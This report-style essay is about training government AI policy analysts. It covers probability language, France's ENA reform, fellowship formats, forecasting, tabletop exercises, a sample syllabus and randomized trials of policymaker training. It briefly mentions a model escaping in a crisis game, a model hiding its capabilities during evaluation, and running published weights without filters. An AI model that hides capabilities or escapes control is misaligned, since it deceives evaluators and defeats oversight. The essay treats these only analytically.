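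A doctorate is too slow for most AI analysts. A student who started one in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, might only be finishing now. RAND looks for just 10 to 20 new doctoral students a year. It has added a shorter degree, a Master of Technology Policy, which its accreditor's listing dates to 2025 (WSCUC, *RAND School of Public Policy*).

### Agreed words for probability

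New analysts at the CIA's Sherman Kent School, which opened in 2000, start with a programme in thinking, writing and briefing that also covers warning and how to detect an adversary's deception, according to the CIA's *Training Resources* (2007). Analysts can return for advanced courses throughout their careers, but one-year fellows don't have that opportunity.

Kent's best-known lesson, that people read different odds into the same words, came from a mistake. In 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*,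 he proposed fixing the meaning of such words, so that "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points.

American intelligence agencies now follow a common standard in which "likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. Analysts must also describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, and say when a judgement has changed. They must distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in that estimate. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a 90% estimate that rests on one doubtful source.

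Advice on AI needs agreed words for probability. In its November letter to the prime minister, AISI warned that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them. One minister might take "could" to mean 10% and another 60%, and they would then argue about policy without noticing that they disagreed about how likely this was. Agreed words let someone check a forecast afterwards, though they won't make it correct. Only trials can show whether training makes forecasts more accurate.

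### France's school for officials

France founded the École nationale d'administration (ENA) in 1945, partly to stop the great state bodies from choosing their own recruits. Future senior officials sat a common entrance examination and took a common course, whichever ministry they later joined. They learned to write and argue in similar ways, which made it easier to work with officials they had never met. Critics thought these shared habits marked a closed elite. Bassères (2021) found in *Préfiguration de l'Institut national du service public (INSP)*, a report for the government, that 70% of ENA's students in 2020 had a father in a senior professional or managerial job.

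ENA ranked its students at the end of the course, and they chose their posts in order of rank. Employers had to take whoever picked them. Stanislas Guerini, then the minister responsible, asked in the Assemblée nationale how anyone could justify a ranking at the age of 25 that determined a whole career.

The ranking also damaged the teaching. To compare students fairly, ENA had to give them the same lessons and tests, so it couldn't prepare one for diplomacy and another for running hospitals. Students neglected whatever didn't count towards their rank. Bassères calculated that subjects already tested in the entrance examination took up 42% of teaching hours for the 2018–19 cohort. When ENA surveyed an earlier cohort 18 months into their jobs, 62% thought their skills matched their post, but 63% were dissatisfied with the content of the teaching and 81% said they also needed other skills.

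A new school, the Institut national du service public, replaced ENA in January 2022. An essay in Revue Politique et Parlementaire calls ENA a scapegoat that the government offered to a discontented public. That may well be true, since most of the former students' complaints called for a better timetable rather than a new institution.

The new school lasts 24 months, including 11 in the field, and aims to teach 23 competences. After their placements, students choose some of their subjects to suit the career they want, and at the end of the course employers decide whom to hire. INSP's *Bilan 2022* (2025) reports that applications rose by 63.5% in three years, though the rise is 45% if a new entry route for diplomats is excluded. The September 2025 intake was the first with as many women as men. But 32.3% of that intake had held means-tested student grants, about the same share as in ENA's last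 two intakes, even though the school had also reformed its entrance examination.

An AI course can copy the better parts of this reform by testing people on arrival, letting them skip what they already know, and letting the host office choose its analyst. The grant figures suggest that a body that wants a wider range of people will have to put more effort into admissions.

### What AI programmes teach now

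Horizon's part-time training in government and policy writing lasts ten weeks, according to Rutgers, and ends with a weekend in Washington where fellows meet dozens of experts, according to Binghamton University. The 2026 training also covered policy debates on AI and biosecurity, according to Opportunity Desk. Applicants may have learned about their technology through a job, research or serious private study, according to *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026).

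Two GovAI fellowships teach mainly through projects, as RAND does, but over twelve weeks. The *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* gives fellows two weeks to explore the field before they settle on a research question with a supervisor. They spend the other ten weeks on the research, alongside workshops, seminars and question sessions with experts. The *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* follows the same pattern in London for people who would rather organise an event or write policy memos than do research.

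*AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* describes a twelve-week fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It starts with two weeks in Washington, where fellows train on AI systems and policy problems, meet their supervisors and plan their projects. They then spend ten weeks on those projects, on subjects such as chip export controls or AI-enabled cyberattacks. Each week, fellows meet a mentor, receive coaching and attend a session on work in progress. If each of these lasts an hour, they get three hours of guidance in a 40-hour week. More than half of the last cohort stayed on for another 4 to 12 weeks, so twelve weeks may be too short for a publishable project, although some fellows may have stayed only for an income while they looked for a job.

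Johns Hopkins University planned a more concentrated course for September 2026, which would bring 20 to 25 early-career researchers and practitioners to Washington for three weeks. It would begin with a session to fill gaps in their knowledge of AI and government. Full days of lectures, seminars and group work would follow, on subjects such as frontier AI legislation and new institutions. The groups could finish by drafting a model law or designing a new evaluation.

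Serving officials have much less time. Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy ran its *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* for congressional staff on Friday evenings in spring 2026. Staff studied cases in which technology had determined whether a policy succeeded or failed, which is useful for anyone writing a law but isn't training in frontier AI. That summer, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, held a shorter evening course, the *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*. It had an introductory session on AI and one session each on regulation, security, elections and free speech, energy, and public health.

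| | Length | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| **Horizon** | Ten weeks part-time, plus a weekend | Government procedure, memos, policy analysis |
| **GovAI, Washington** | 12 weeks full-time, about 480 hours | Two weeks choosing a question, ten weeks of research |
| **IAPS** | 12 weeks full-time, about 480 hours | Two weeks of training, ten weeks on projects |
| **Johns Hopkins** | 14 full days, about 100 hours | Lectures, seminars and group projects |
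| **Georgetown** | Six sessions of 2½ hours, 15 hours in all | Case studies of how policies depend on technology |
| **R Street** | Six sessions of 2 hours, 12 hours in all | A reception, then a talk and discussion |

The totals for full-time programmes assume a 40-hour week, or seven hours a day at Johns Hopkins.

Online courses reach more people. BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit, sets readings on AI safety and governance, which students discuss in small groups with a facilitator. In India, civil servants can take introductory AI courses on iGOT Karmayogi, the government's training platform. Courses on that scale tend to teach officials how to use AI at work, which won't help them much in judging a developer's claim that its new model is safe.

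### Five skills

An analyst who understands how models are built and tested can tell an official where a proposed rule would take effect. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text and other data, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, and finally add tools and filters. A filter can block a dangerous answer while the ability to produce it stays in the model. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), users can run it without the filter. A minister who orders a company to "remove" a capability needs to know which of these stages the order would affect.

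**Reading evaluation results** takes some statistics. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company attack in three of ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 7% to 65%. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of 74%. An analyst who knows this won't tell a minister that one model is "twice as dangerous" as another because it succeeded six times instead of three. The analyst will also ask which version the testers used, how much computing power they gave it, and whether anyone was defending the network.

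**Forecasting** lets an analyst estimate how long a policy is likely to last. An official drafting a rule that takes two years to come into force needs an estimate of what models will do by then. Students can learn to specify an event and a date, estimate its probability starting from how often similar things have happened, and revise that estimate as evidence arrives. None of the six programmes in the table lists forecasting in its outline, though GovAI has staff who forecast AI progress and could teach it to the fellows they supervise.

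An analyst who knows government procedure can find the person who is able to act and reach them in time. Even an excellent amendment to an AI bill would be of almost no use in late December 2026, days before the bill lapses. The same idea might still work as a condition in a government contract, which an agency could impose without a new law.

**Short written advice** makes the other four skills useful to a reader who has only ten minutes. The writer has to put the decision first, give only the relevant evidence, and keep only the caveats that would change the reader's mind. Research fellowships can neglect this skill, because a fellow who spends ten weeks on a long report may never have to reduce it to a page.

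### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, players work through an imaginary crisis around a table. The organiser first chooses what they should learn, for example who may warn hospitals about a dangerous model, and on what evidence. The organiser then writes a scenario and gives each player a role with its own aims and information. Here, players might represent the health minister, an in-house institute, the developer, the national cyber agency and a hospital group.

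The exercise might open with the developer telling the government, late on a Friday, that its unreleased model has found a flaw in hospital software. The players have thirty minutes to decide what to do. The organiser then introduces new information, which designers call an inject. For example, a journalist has the story, or the institute discovers that it tested an older version of the model. The players respond, and a referee decides what follows from their choices. After two or three rounds, everyone leaves their role and reconstructs what happened, including who knew what and which decisions came too late. Somebody lists the gaps in law, staffing or contact lists and assigns each one to a person who can fix it.

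The American cyber security agency, CISA, ran a four-hour exercise of this kind in June 2024 with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. It used lessons from that exercise and a second one to write a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents.

Players in a crisis game discover problems they might miss on paper, such as two agencies each expecting the other to call the developer. Engineers also experience how little time officials have, and officials learn which questions engineers can't answer within a few days. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped design crisis games during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Games help with this because an opposing player may well think of one.

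The result of a crisis exercise is poor evidence about what will happen, because the organiser chose the crisis and the referee chose the consequences. If the model escapes in four games out of five, that 80% is not an estimate of the real probability. Players also risk nothing by being bold, and few of them know how a real minister or chief executive would behave. A vivid scenario can also make an unlikely event seem likely. Organisers can reduce that danger by collecting players' probability estimates before and after the game, and asking anyone whose estimate has moved to name the evidence that moved it.

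### Briefing leaders directly

Some governments also teach their most senior leaders about AI. On 25 April 2025 the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo held a group study session on the subject. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, explained AI and suggested policies. The members discussed his suggestions, and Xi Jinping, the party leader, then spoke about self-reliance in AI and the need to prevent its risks. The Politburo had held a similar session in 2018.

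A leader who hears a scientist directly doesn't depend on an aide's summary, and China's officials learn from the publicity that the subject matters to their superiors. But one session gives leaders little practice in judging disputed claims, and a member who doubts the lecturer may hesitate to say so in front of Xi. The session also can't prepare anyone for a model released a month later. A government that briefs its leaders therefore still needs analysts nearby who can answer follow-up questions, and the briefing may help most by teaching leaders what to ask them.

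### How quickly lessons go out of date

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. A lecturer could correctly have told students in March that frontier models could barely begin such tasks, but the claim would have been badly wrong by the time those students repeated it to a senator in September.

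They might also have made the opposite mistake. On the same day in September, the foundation reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with a different harness (the software that feeds the model information and carries out its actions). That harness had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory. The 62.7% came from the standard harness, so it is the figure to compare with other models' scores. Students who learn to ask about the harness can still use that lesson after both scores are obsolete.

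How often teachers need to revise part of a course depends on how quickly its content becomes wrong. Suppose a lesson starts out correct, and half of its remaining correct statements become wrong every *h* months. After *t* months, the share still right is 0.5^(*t*/*h*), so a teacher who wants at least 80% of the lesson to be right must revise it before *t* reaches about 0.32*h*. If *h* is six months for statements about what current models can do, the teacher must revise them about every two months. If *h* is ten years for legislative procedure, revising about every three years is enough. Both values of *h* are guesses, but even if each is wrong by a factor of two, the second interval is still at least about five times the first.

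So a yearly rewrite of the whole course makes little sense. Teachers should write the session on current models in the week they give it, and put a date on every score. They can check the material on laws and institutions each term, and leave the statistics teaching mostly unchanged. They should update the course immediately after some events, such as when a model beats the best score in the slides by a wide margin, or an evaluator withdraws a test because its questions were faulty.

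Graduates need updates as well. At a half-life of six months, only half of what Horizon's next fellows learn about current models in January will still be true in July, around when they start work, and only an eighth by the time a one-year placement ends. A two-page update every two months, with a list of earlier statements that are no longer true, would take little work and might be more useful than another week of lectures.

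### Ideological slant

R Street Institute describes its course as nonpartisan and as a look at AI policy through a "market-oriented lens". The two descriptions are compatible, because members of either party can favour markets. The institute's staff present its own research, and common themes include the benefits of competition and "the pitfalls of picking winners and losers". Congressional aides can tell the course's viewpoint from its description and look elsewhere for the case for regulation. But a busy aide may take only one AI course, and twelve hours of teaching from one think tank could then supply most of what a legislator's office knows about AI policy.

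Critics charge that safety-focused programmes narrow the range of views while appearing neutral, and the programmes' selection criteria give this some support. GovAI looks for a serious interest in "successfully navigating the transition to a world with advanced AI". IAPS treats interest and fluency in its own topics as a key part of selection. People who think advanced AI is decades away, or that talk of it distracts from surveillance and bad working conditions, may not apply. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that governments should put resilience ahead of measures built around superintelligence. Students will probably learn a weak version of that argument unless they hear it from someone who believes it.

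The programmes can reply that people who study earthquakes also tend to worry about them, and that the events of 2026 have made frontier AI hard to dismiss. GovAI also says it is committed to political and intellectual diversity, and its network includes people who have worked at the conservative Heritage Foundation, but party balance doesn't resolve this criticism, any more than it did for Horizon. Several of these programmes also draw on the same philanthropic network as Horizon, which makes them less likely to correct each other's blind spots.

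Every course has a point of view, because someone has to decide what to leave out. But it can publish the full reading list and invite people who reject its main premise to teach a session, rather than just appear on a panel. Students should also have to write the best case against their own position, marked by someone who holds the opposing view and can tell whether they have understood it.

### An illustrative twelve-week course

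The following syllabus is an illustration that nobody has tested. It assumes a mixed group of engineers and officials who keep their jobs and study eight hours a week: two of teaching, four of practical work and two of writing. The total is 96 hours over 12 weeks, about as many hours as the Johns Hopkins course.

| Week | Subject | Practical work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | Take a test in all five skills and write a one-page memo before any teaching |
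| 2 | How developers build models | Train a very small model and compare it before and after instruction training |
| 3 | Safeguards and model access | Test an open model's filters in a closed system, and list what a customer could not have found |
| 4 | Uncertainty in evaluations | Recalculate the results of a published test with few runs |
| 5 | Comparing evaluations | Explain why one model has two different scores |
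| 6 | Forecasting | Write ten forecasts about events due before week 12 |
| 7 | Threat assessment | Trace what an attacker would still need after obtaining a capable model |
| 8 | Government procedure | Find out who can act, under which law and by what date |
| 9 | Policy options | Estimate the cost of three measures, and of doing nothing |
| 10 | Opposing views | Write the case against one's own position for an opponent to mark |
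| 11 | Tabletop exercise | Play the hospital scenario and assign each gap to someone |
| 12 | Assessment | Score the forecasts and write the final memo |

Engineers who pass the technical part of the first test can spend weeks 2 and 3 in a legislator's office. Officials who already know procedure can spend week 8 with an evaluation team.

For the final memo, students have four hours to read four documents and write 500 words advising a health minister on whether to order hospitals to disconnect an old appointments system within a week. In the first document, a developer announces that its new model can break into the system. In the second, a public institute reports three successes in ten attempts, on a network with no defenders. Hospital managers warn in the third that disconnection would cancel 40,000 appointments, and according to a legal note, the minister can give orders only to public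 hospitals. The institute tested an older version of the model than the one announced, which students will notice only if they compare the model numbers.

The marker gives 25 points for using the evidence correctly, including the difference in versions, 20 for a recommendation that the minister has the power to carry out, and 20 for a clear probability that a named event will happen by a named date. The drawbacks of acting and of waiting are worth 15 points, the best objection 10, and the new evidence that would change the advice 10. "The model poses a serious risk to hospitals" would get almost no points. "We think it unlikely (about 30%) that an attacker will use this flaw to shut down a public hospital's appointments before 1 March" would get most of the points for probability if the rest of the memo supported the number.

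At two o'clock the students learn that the institute has tested the new version, which succeeded in nine of ten attempts. They have thirty minutes to revise the memo and must say which judgements they changed and why. The marker then gives the memo to an official who hasn't seen the documents, takes it back after two minutes, and asks the official what it recommended and how likely the attack was. If the official's answers don't match the memo, the student rewrites it. Even a careful reader can change the meaning, as Ofcom did in April when it turned AISI's "substantially" more capable into "incrementally".

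## Testing whether training changes judgement

A student who writes a good memo at the end of an AI course may have been able to write it on the first day. Comparing it with a memo from week one helps, but people also improve through practice, their jobs and following the news. To find out what a course adds, its organisers need to compare its students with similar people who did not take it, and the safest way to get such a group is to assign places at random. Most trials that have done this tested training in other subjects, such as econometrics and geopolitical forecasting, so anyone designing an AI course has to judge how far the results apply to theirs.

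### An econometrics lottery in Pakistan

In late 2020 a civil service academy in Pakistan let three economists assign its trainees to different books by lottery. The academy doesn't normally allow such experiments, but the pandemic had moved its teaching online and its usual rules covered only on-site training. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, call the trainees "deputy ministers". They were newly recruited officials, not politicians, aged about 27 on average and entering an elite service that takes about 200 of 15,000 candidates a year. *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, describes them as well into their careers, which seems inconsistent with their having just joined.

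Each official chose between two books. *Mastering 'Metrics*, by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, explains how to tell cause from coincidence in data. *Mindsight*, by Daniel Siegel, is a self-help book. Officials who chose *Mastering 'Metrics* had a 60% chance of getting it, and those who chose *Mindsight* had a 15% chance of getting *Mastering 'Metrics* instead. Officials who received *Mastering 'Metrics* were therefore more likely to have wanted it, so the researchers took each official's choice into account to separate the effect of the book from the effect of wanting it.

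Officials then wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising their book and the other applying it to their job. The workshop counted for 5% of their graduation requirements, and the best essays won vouchers worth up to $150. In March 2021 each group met on Zoom for presentations by the prizewinners, a lecture by their book's author and a discussion. The self-help group did all of this too, so essay practice, prizes and attention from researchers can't explain a difference between the groups.

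After the lecture, the econometrics group rated the importance of quantitative analysis about 1.5 points higher on a five-point scale than the self-help group, whose average was 3. The two groups rated qualitative analysis about the same. The academy's own exams, taken about six months after the training, are more convincing evidence than the ratings. Trained officials scored 0.5 standard deviations higher in public policy and 0.8 higher in research methods. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.5 would move an official from the middle of the class to about the 69th percentile, and a gain of 0.8 to about the 79th. Scores for teamwork did not change.

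In May 2021 the researchers asked both groups to imagine running Kuchlak, a poor district in Balochistan, with enough money either to deworm schoolchildren or to install computer labs in schools. The officials said how much they would pay for a randomised trial of the two policies, for ordinary data comparing schools, or for the advice of a senior bureaucrat. The self-help group offered an average of about 225,000 rupees of public funds for a trial, and the econometrics group offered about 757,000 more. The headline claim of a 300% increase comes from these figures.

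The claim no longer held after the researchers showed everyone the results of a real deworming trial. The self-help group's average offer rose to about 929,000 rupees. The trained group still offered 1.39 million rupees more, but that was now a difference of 150%. For ordinary data, trained officials offered about half as much as the self-help group before seeing the results, and about 37% less afterwards. All these sums were stated intentions. The question about ordinary data had also already revealed what the data showed, so nobody had much reason to pay for the data.

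In the deworming trial, treated children went on to earn 13% more per hour up to 20 years later. The share of trained officials who chose deworming over computer labs rose from 40% before they saw this result to 80% afterwards. The self-help group's choices hardly changed.

### Who changed their minds, and why

Before seeing the evidence, officials in both groups guessed on average that deworming raised earnings by about 5%. Only trained officials who had guessed below 13% became more likely to choose deworming. Those who had guessed higher tended to lower their estimates, as they should have, but mostly kept the same policy. This suggests that trained officials compared the evidence with their existing beliefs, because general enthusiasm for deworming would have made those with higher guesses more likely to choose it too. A few officials in the self-help group revised their beliefs in the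 opposite direction to the evidence.

Still, the evidence was a short summary of one trial, with no mention that the children lived in Kenya. A careful adviser would want to know whether worms were as common in Kuchlak before spending the budget there. The exercise can't distinguish better judgement from a new readiness to believe anything labelled a randomised trial. An AI course could have the same fault if its graduates learned to trust model evaluations without asking how closely the test resembled a real network.

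Officials may also have told the researchers what they wanted to hear. Naseer delivered the workshop, and the academy's director asked officials to copy Naseer in on their essays. After months of writing about causal evidence, officials had to tell the same research team how much they valued it. The researchers tried to counter this by recommending the computer labs just before officials chose, saying that "IT is the future", but one sentence could do little to offset a whole workshop. The exam results are less open to this bias because the academy set the exams for its own purposes.

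Mehmood and colleagues report "essentially no attrition" but say two pages later that roughly ten percent of officials dropped out. Of the 213 officials in the cohort, the exam results cover 190 (11% missing) and the willingness-to-pay results cover 180 (15% missing). Yet in the paper's own attrition check, about 6% of the self-help group is missing for the willingness-to-pay questions, with almost no difference between the groups.

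Missing people are unlikely to explain the exam results. If a tenth of the self-help group was missing and would have scored two standard deviations above the rest, including them would shrink the gap by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The policy choice result is a little more sensitive to missing people. If 15% of trained officials were missing and all of them would have rejected deworming, the share choosing it would fall from 80% to 68%.

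Sample size is a bigger problem for the results that showed no effect. The researchers say about 200 officials were enough to detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, but the usual formula puts the smallest detectable effect at about 0.4. Their estimate for teamwork is close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.36 to a gain of 0.40. The training could therefore have made officials noticeably worse at teamwork without the trial detecting it.

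It is also unclear from the trial whether reluctant students learn as much as keen ones. Officials who had asked for the econometrics book gained about 1.0 standard deviation in research methods from receiving it, while those who had asked for the self-help book gained about 0.5 from receiving the econometrics book instead. The difference could be due to chance in a sample this small, but if it is real, it would matter a good deal to a government deciding whether to make AI training compulsory.

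Later results are more impressive but harder to check. Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023), in conference slides also titled *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, report what officials did in their jobs a year after the training. Trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for the policy backed by trial evidence, and recommended three times as much money. They did not favour policies for which the researchers had shown them no such evidence. If these results hold up, they are much stronger evidence that training changes judgement than officials' answers about an imaginary district.

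But the researchers registered their hypotheses only in December 2022, more than a year after the working paper came out. The registration, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), describes the budget data as already available. Researchers register hypotheses in advance so that they can't pick whichever result looks best, and a late registration doesn't give that protection. A second trial, with 230 tax officers, could show whether the result repeats, but the team had not yet analysed it in January 2023. Mehmood's CV (2024) listed the working paper as submitted to a journal. Mehmood's website doesn't list it among papers published or under revision.

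### Courses that push opinion one way

In *AI Education as State Capacity* (2024), the same three economists, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, randomly assigned elite Pakistani officials to AI workshops. Those who attended became more willing to adopt AI and directed more money to digitisation. Exposing some officials to what the researchers call "AI fairness activism" reduced both their willingness to adopt AI and the money they directed to digitisation. Citizens rated the efforts of trained officials more highly, especially in land disputes, and rated officials exposed to the activism lower.

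An earlier registration, *Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), describes a plan to divide 300 officials among a course on the benefits of AI, a course on its harms, and no course. This is a good design for showing how far a teacher's slant affects students. But organisers of an AI programme who count a change of opinion as success could produce one by inviting only speakers who share their views. To find out whether judgement has improved, organisers have to test students on questions that have right answers.

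### Confidence without knowledge

The British government has run a trial with a less favourable result. Its Evaluation Academy prepares civil servants to teach colleagues how to find out whether policies work. According to the Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy 2025* (2025), participants met for five days over two weeks in July 2025. In the first week, they worked in three groups. Experts taught each group three of the course's ten modules and coached its members in teaching them. In the second week, participants taught those modules to people from the other groups.

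The task force, a joint unit of the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, used a waitlist design. It randomly assigned some civil servants to the July course and others to a waiting list, and compared the two groups before the waiting-list group had any training. Everyone can eventually take the course, which makes random assignment easier to defend. But the comparison ends once the people on the list start the course, so the trial can't measure effects that last for years.

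Participants rated their confidence in delivering evaluation training about one point higher on a five-point scale, and had eight more people in their evaluation networks across government. They also did slightly better on a test of evaluation knowledge, but the difference was not statistically significant. The task force attributes this to participants' existing knowledge, since departments could nominate only people with evaluation experience. The course had places for 64 people. Even with another 64 on the waiting list, a trial would often miss a knowledge gain smaller than half a standard deviation.

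Eight new contacts are unsurprising after five days with dozens of colleagues, though an analyst may well need someone to call in another department. Increased confidence is harder to interpret. A future trainer who already knows the subject needs confidence, but an analyst who becomes more confident without learning anything may give a minister worse advice. The trial did not test whether participants went on to teach well or whether their students' evaluations improved. Many AI courses have less evidence because they only ask graduates how useful the course was.

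### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts, and forecasters cannot improve it merely by being more confident. The score for each forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average of these scores, and lower is better.

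Suppose four analysts each forecast the same five events, such as five models passing a particular test by June, and four of the events happen.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| 100% for every event | 0.20 |
| 80% for every event | 0.16 |
| 90% for the four that happen, 30% for the one that doesn't | 0.03 |

The analyst who always says 80% is perfectly calibrated over these five events, because four of the five happened, but can't tell a minister which model will fail. The last analyst scores much better by telling the events apart. The analyst who is certain about everything does worse than the one who says 80%, because one wrong forecast adds a full point of error before averaging.

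Training can improve these scores. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. Researchers randomly assigned some of them to less than an hour of training in using past frequencies, updating forecasts and reviewing mistakes. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the untrained group's.

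On a score of 0.20, that would mean an improvement to between about 0.18 and 0.19. A minister might not notice the difference in a single briefing, but it is still worthwhile for an hour of training, and a government that relies on hundreds of forecasts a year would benefit from it. Practice also helped, largely independently of the training.

Unlike most government analysts, these volunteers had chosen to spend months forecasting and found out how accurate they had been. Most advisers never write down a probability that anyone could check later. An AI course can easily copy the hour of training, but its graduates will need a host office that records their forecasts and shows them the results.

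### An analytic technique that did not help

A method can be standard in the profession and still fail to make people more accurate. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first idea. If a model does badly on a dangerous task, for example, it may lack the ability, the testing software may be faulty, or the model may be hiding what it can do. The analyst writes these explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

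Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a task with a known probabilistic answer. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it reduced bias towards a favoured hypothesis, and some sign that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

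Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. They asked analysts from one cohort to judge how likely a person was to belong to each of four fictional tribes. Analysts who had learned the method were better at recognising useful information than colleagues who had not, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. One likely weakness is that the method's table records whether evidence fits an explanation but gives no good way to combine the strength of that fit with how likely the explanation was at the start.

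Adjusting and averaging the analysts' probabilities, which an office could do in a spreadsheet, helped far more. If an analyst gives three rival explanations probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so at least one of them must be too high. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

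Studies this small can't show that the technique is useless. With 25 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The technique may also have other uses, such as showing colleagues how an analyst reached a conclusion. But a course that teaches it for a week should test whether it makes students more accurate, since many people have assumed it does.

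### Whether AI experts can forecast AI

Knowing a great deal about AI doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The institute had seen the same error in a tournament it ran in 2022. AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The experts' Brier score on this question was about 0.84 and the superforecasters' about 0.95, so the experts' knowledge helped a little, but a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than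 either group.

One surprise proves little, because events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve. Even a dozen surprises in AI may be weaker evidence than they look. If progress in general is faster than people expected, forecasts about mathematics, coding and hacking will all be too low for the same reason, and the dozen errors will be closer to one independent error. AISI also underestimated progress when it wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, although few outsiders had better access to models.

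Analysts who have underestimated AI capabilities could raise all their capability forecasts, which would help while the pattern lasted but then lead them to overestimate. They should not apply the same correction to every question about AI. Someone who underestimates next year's test scores may overestimate how quickly hospitals will use the models, because adoption depends on budgets, law and staff. Analysts should keep separate records of their forecasts on capabilities, adoption and harm, and an adviser with a poor record on one of these should say so when giving a minister a forecast about it.

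### How many students a trial needs

Suppose an organiser randomly divides applicants into two equal groups and offers the AI course to one of them. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect of the course in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding an effect when the course has none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. For an effect of 0.5, the formula gives 15.7 / 0.25 = 62.8, so each group needs 63 people.

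| Effect of the course | People in each group | Cohorts of 16, each split in two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 4 |
| 1.4 | 8 | 1 |

A programme the size of TechCongress, with 16 fellows, could split its cohort into two groups of eight, but it would reliably detect only an effect of at least about 1.4 standard deviations, nearly twice the largest exam gain in Pakistan. A course with a useful but ordinary effect would probably appear to have failed. If it did appear to succeed, luck would have exaggerated the measured effect, because only an unusually large difference is statistically significant with groups that small.

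Testing students at the start reduces the number needed. If their scores at the start and end have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, each group needs about 32 people instead of 63. The illustrative syllabus set out earlier already begins with a test of all five skills.

Teaching people together raises the number needed again, because students in one class share a good or bad teacher. In the simplest case, where both groups learn in classes of *m* students, the organiser multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 16 students to a class and ρ at 5%, the multiplier is 1.75, so the organiser needs about 110 people instead of 63.

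### Pooling cohorts and drawing lots

One programme could reach 63 people in each group by splitting eight yearly cohorts, but by the end both the course and the AI models would have changed. Several programmes could reach that number in a year if they agreed on a common test. Suppose four programmes with 16 places each pick their best 32 applicants and draw lots for the places. Together they would have 64 people who took a course and 64 who didn't. That is enough to detect an average effect of 0.5, before allowing for similarities in results among people taught in the same class. The analysis has to compare applicants who got places with those who didn't within each programme, since one programme may attract stronger applicants than another.

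Selectors who don't want to leave their best candidates to chance can admit the clear favourites, reject those who are clearly unsuitable, and draw lots only among applicants whose scores are too close to separate. This gives up some statistical power. If eight of the 16 places go to favourites and 16 near-equal applicants draw lots for the rest, each programme adds only eight people a year to each group, and the four programmes need two years to reach 64 in each group. The result will also apply only to borderline applicants, who may gain more from a course than the favourites do.

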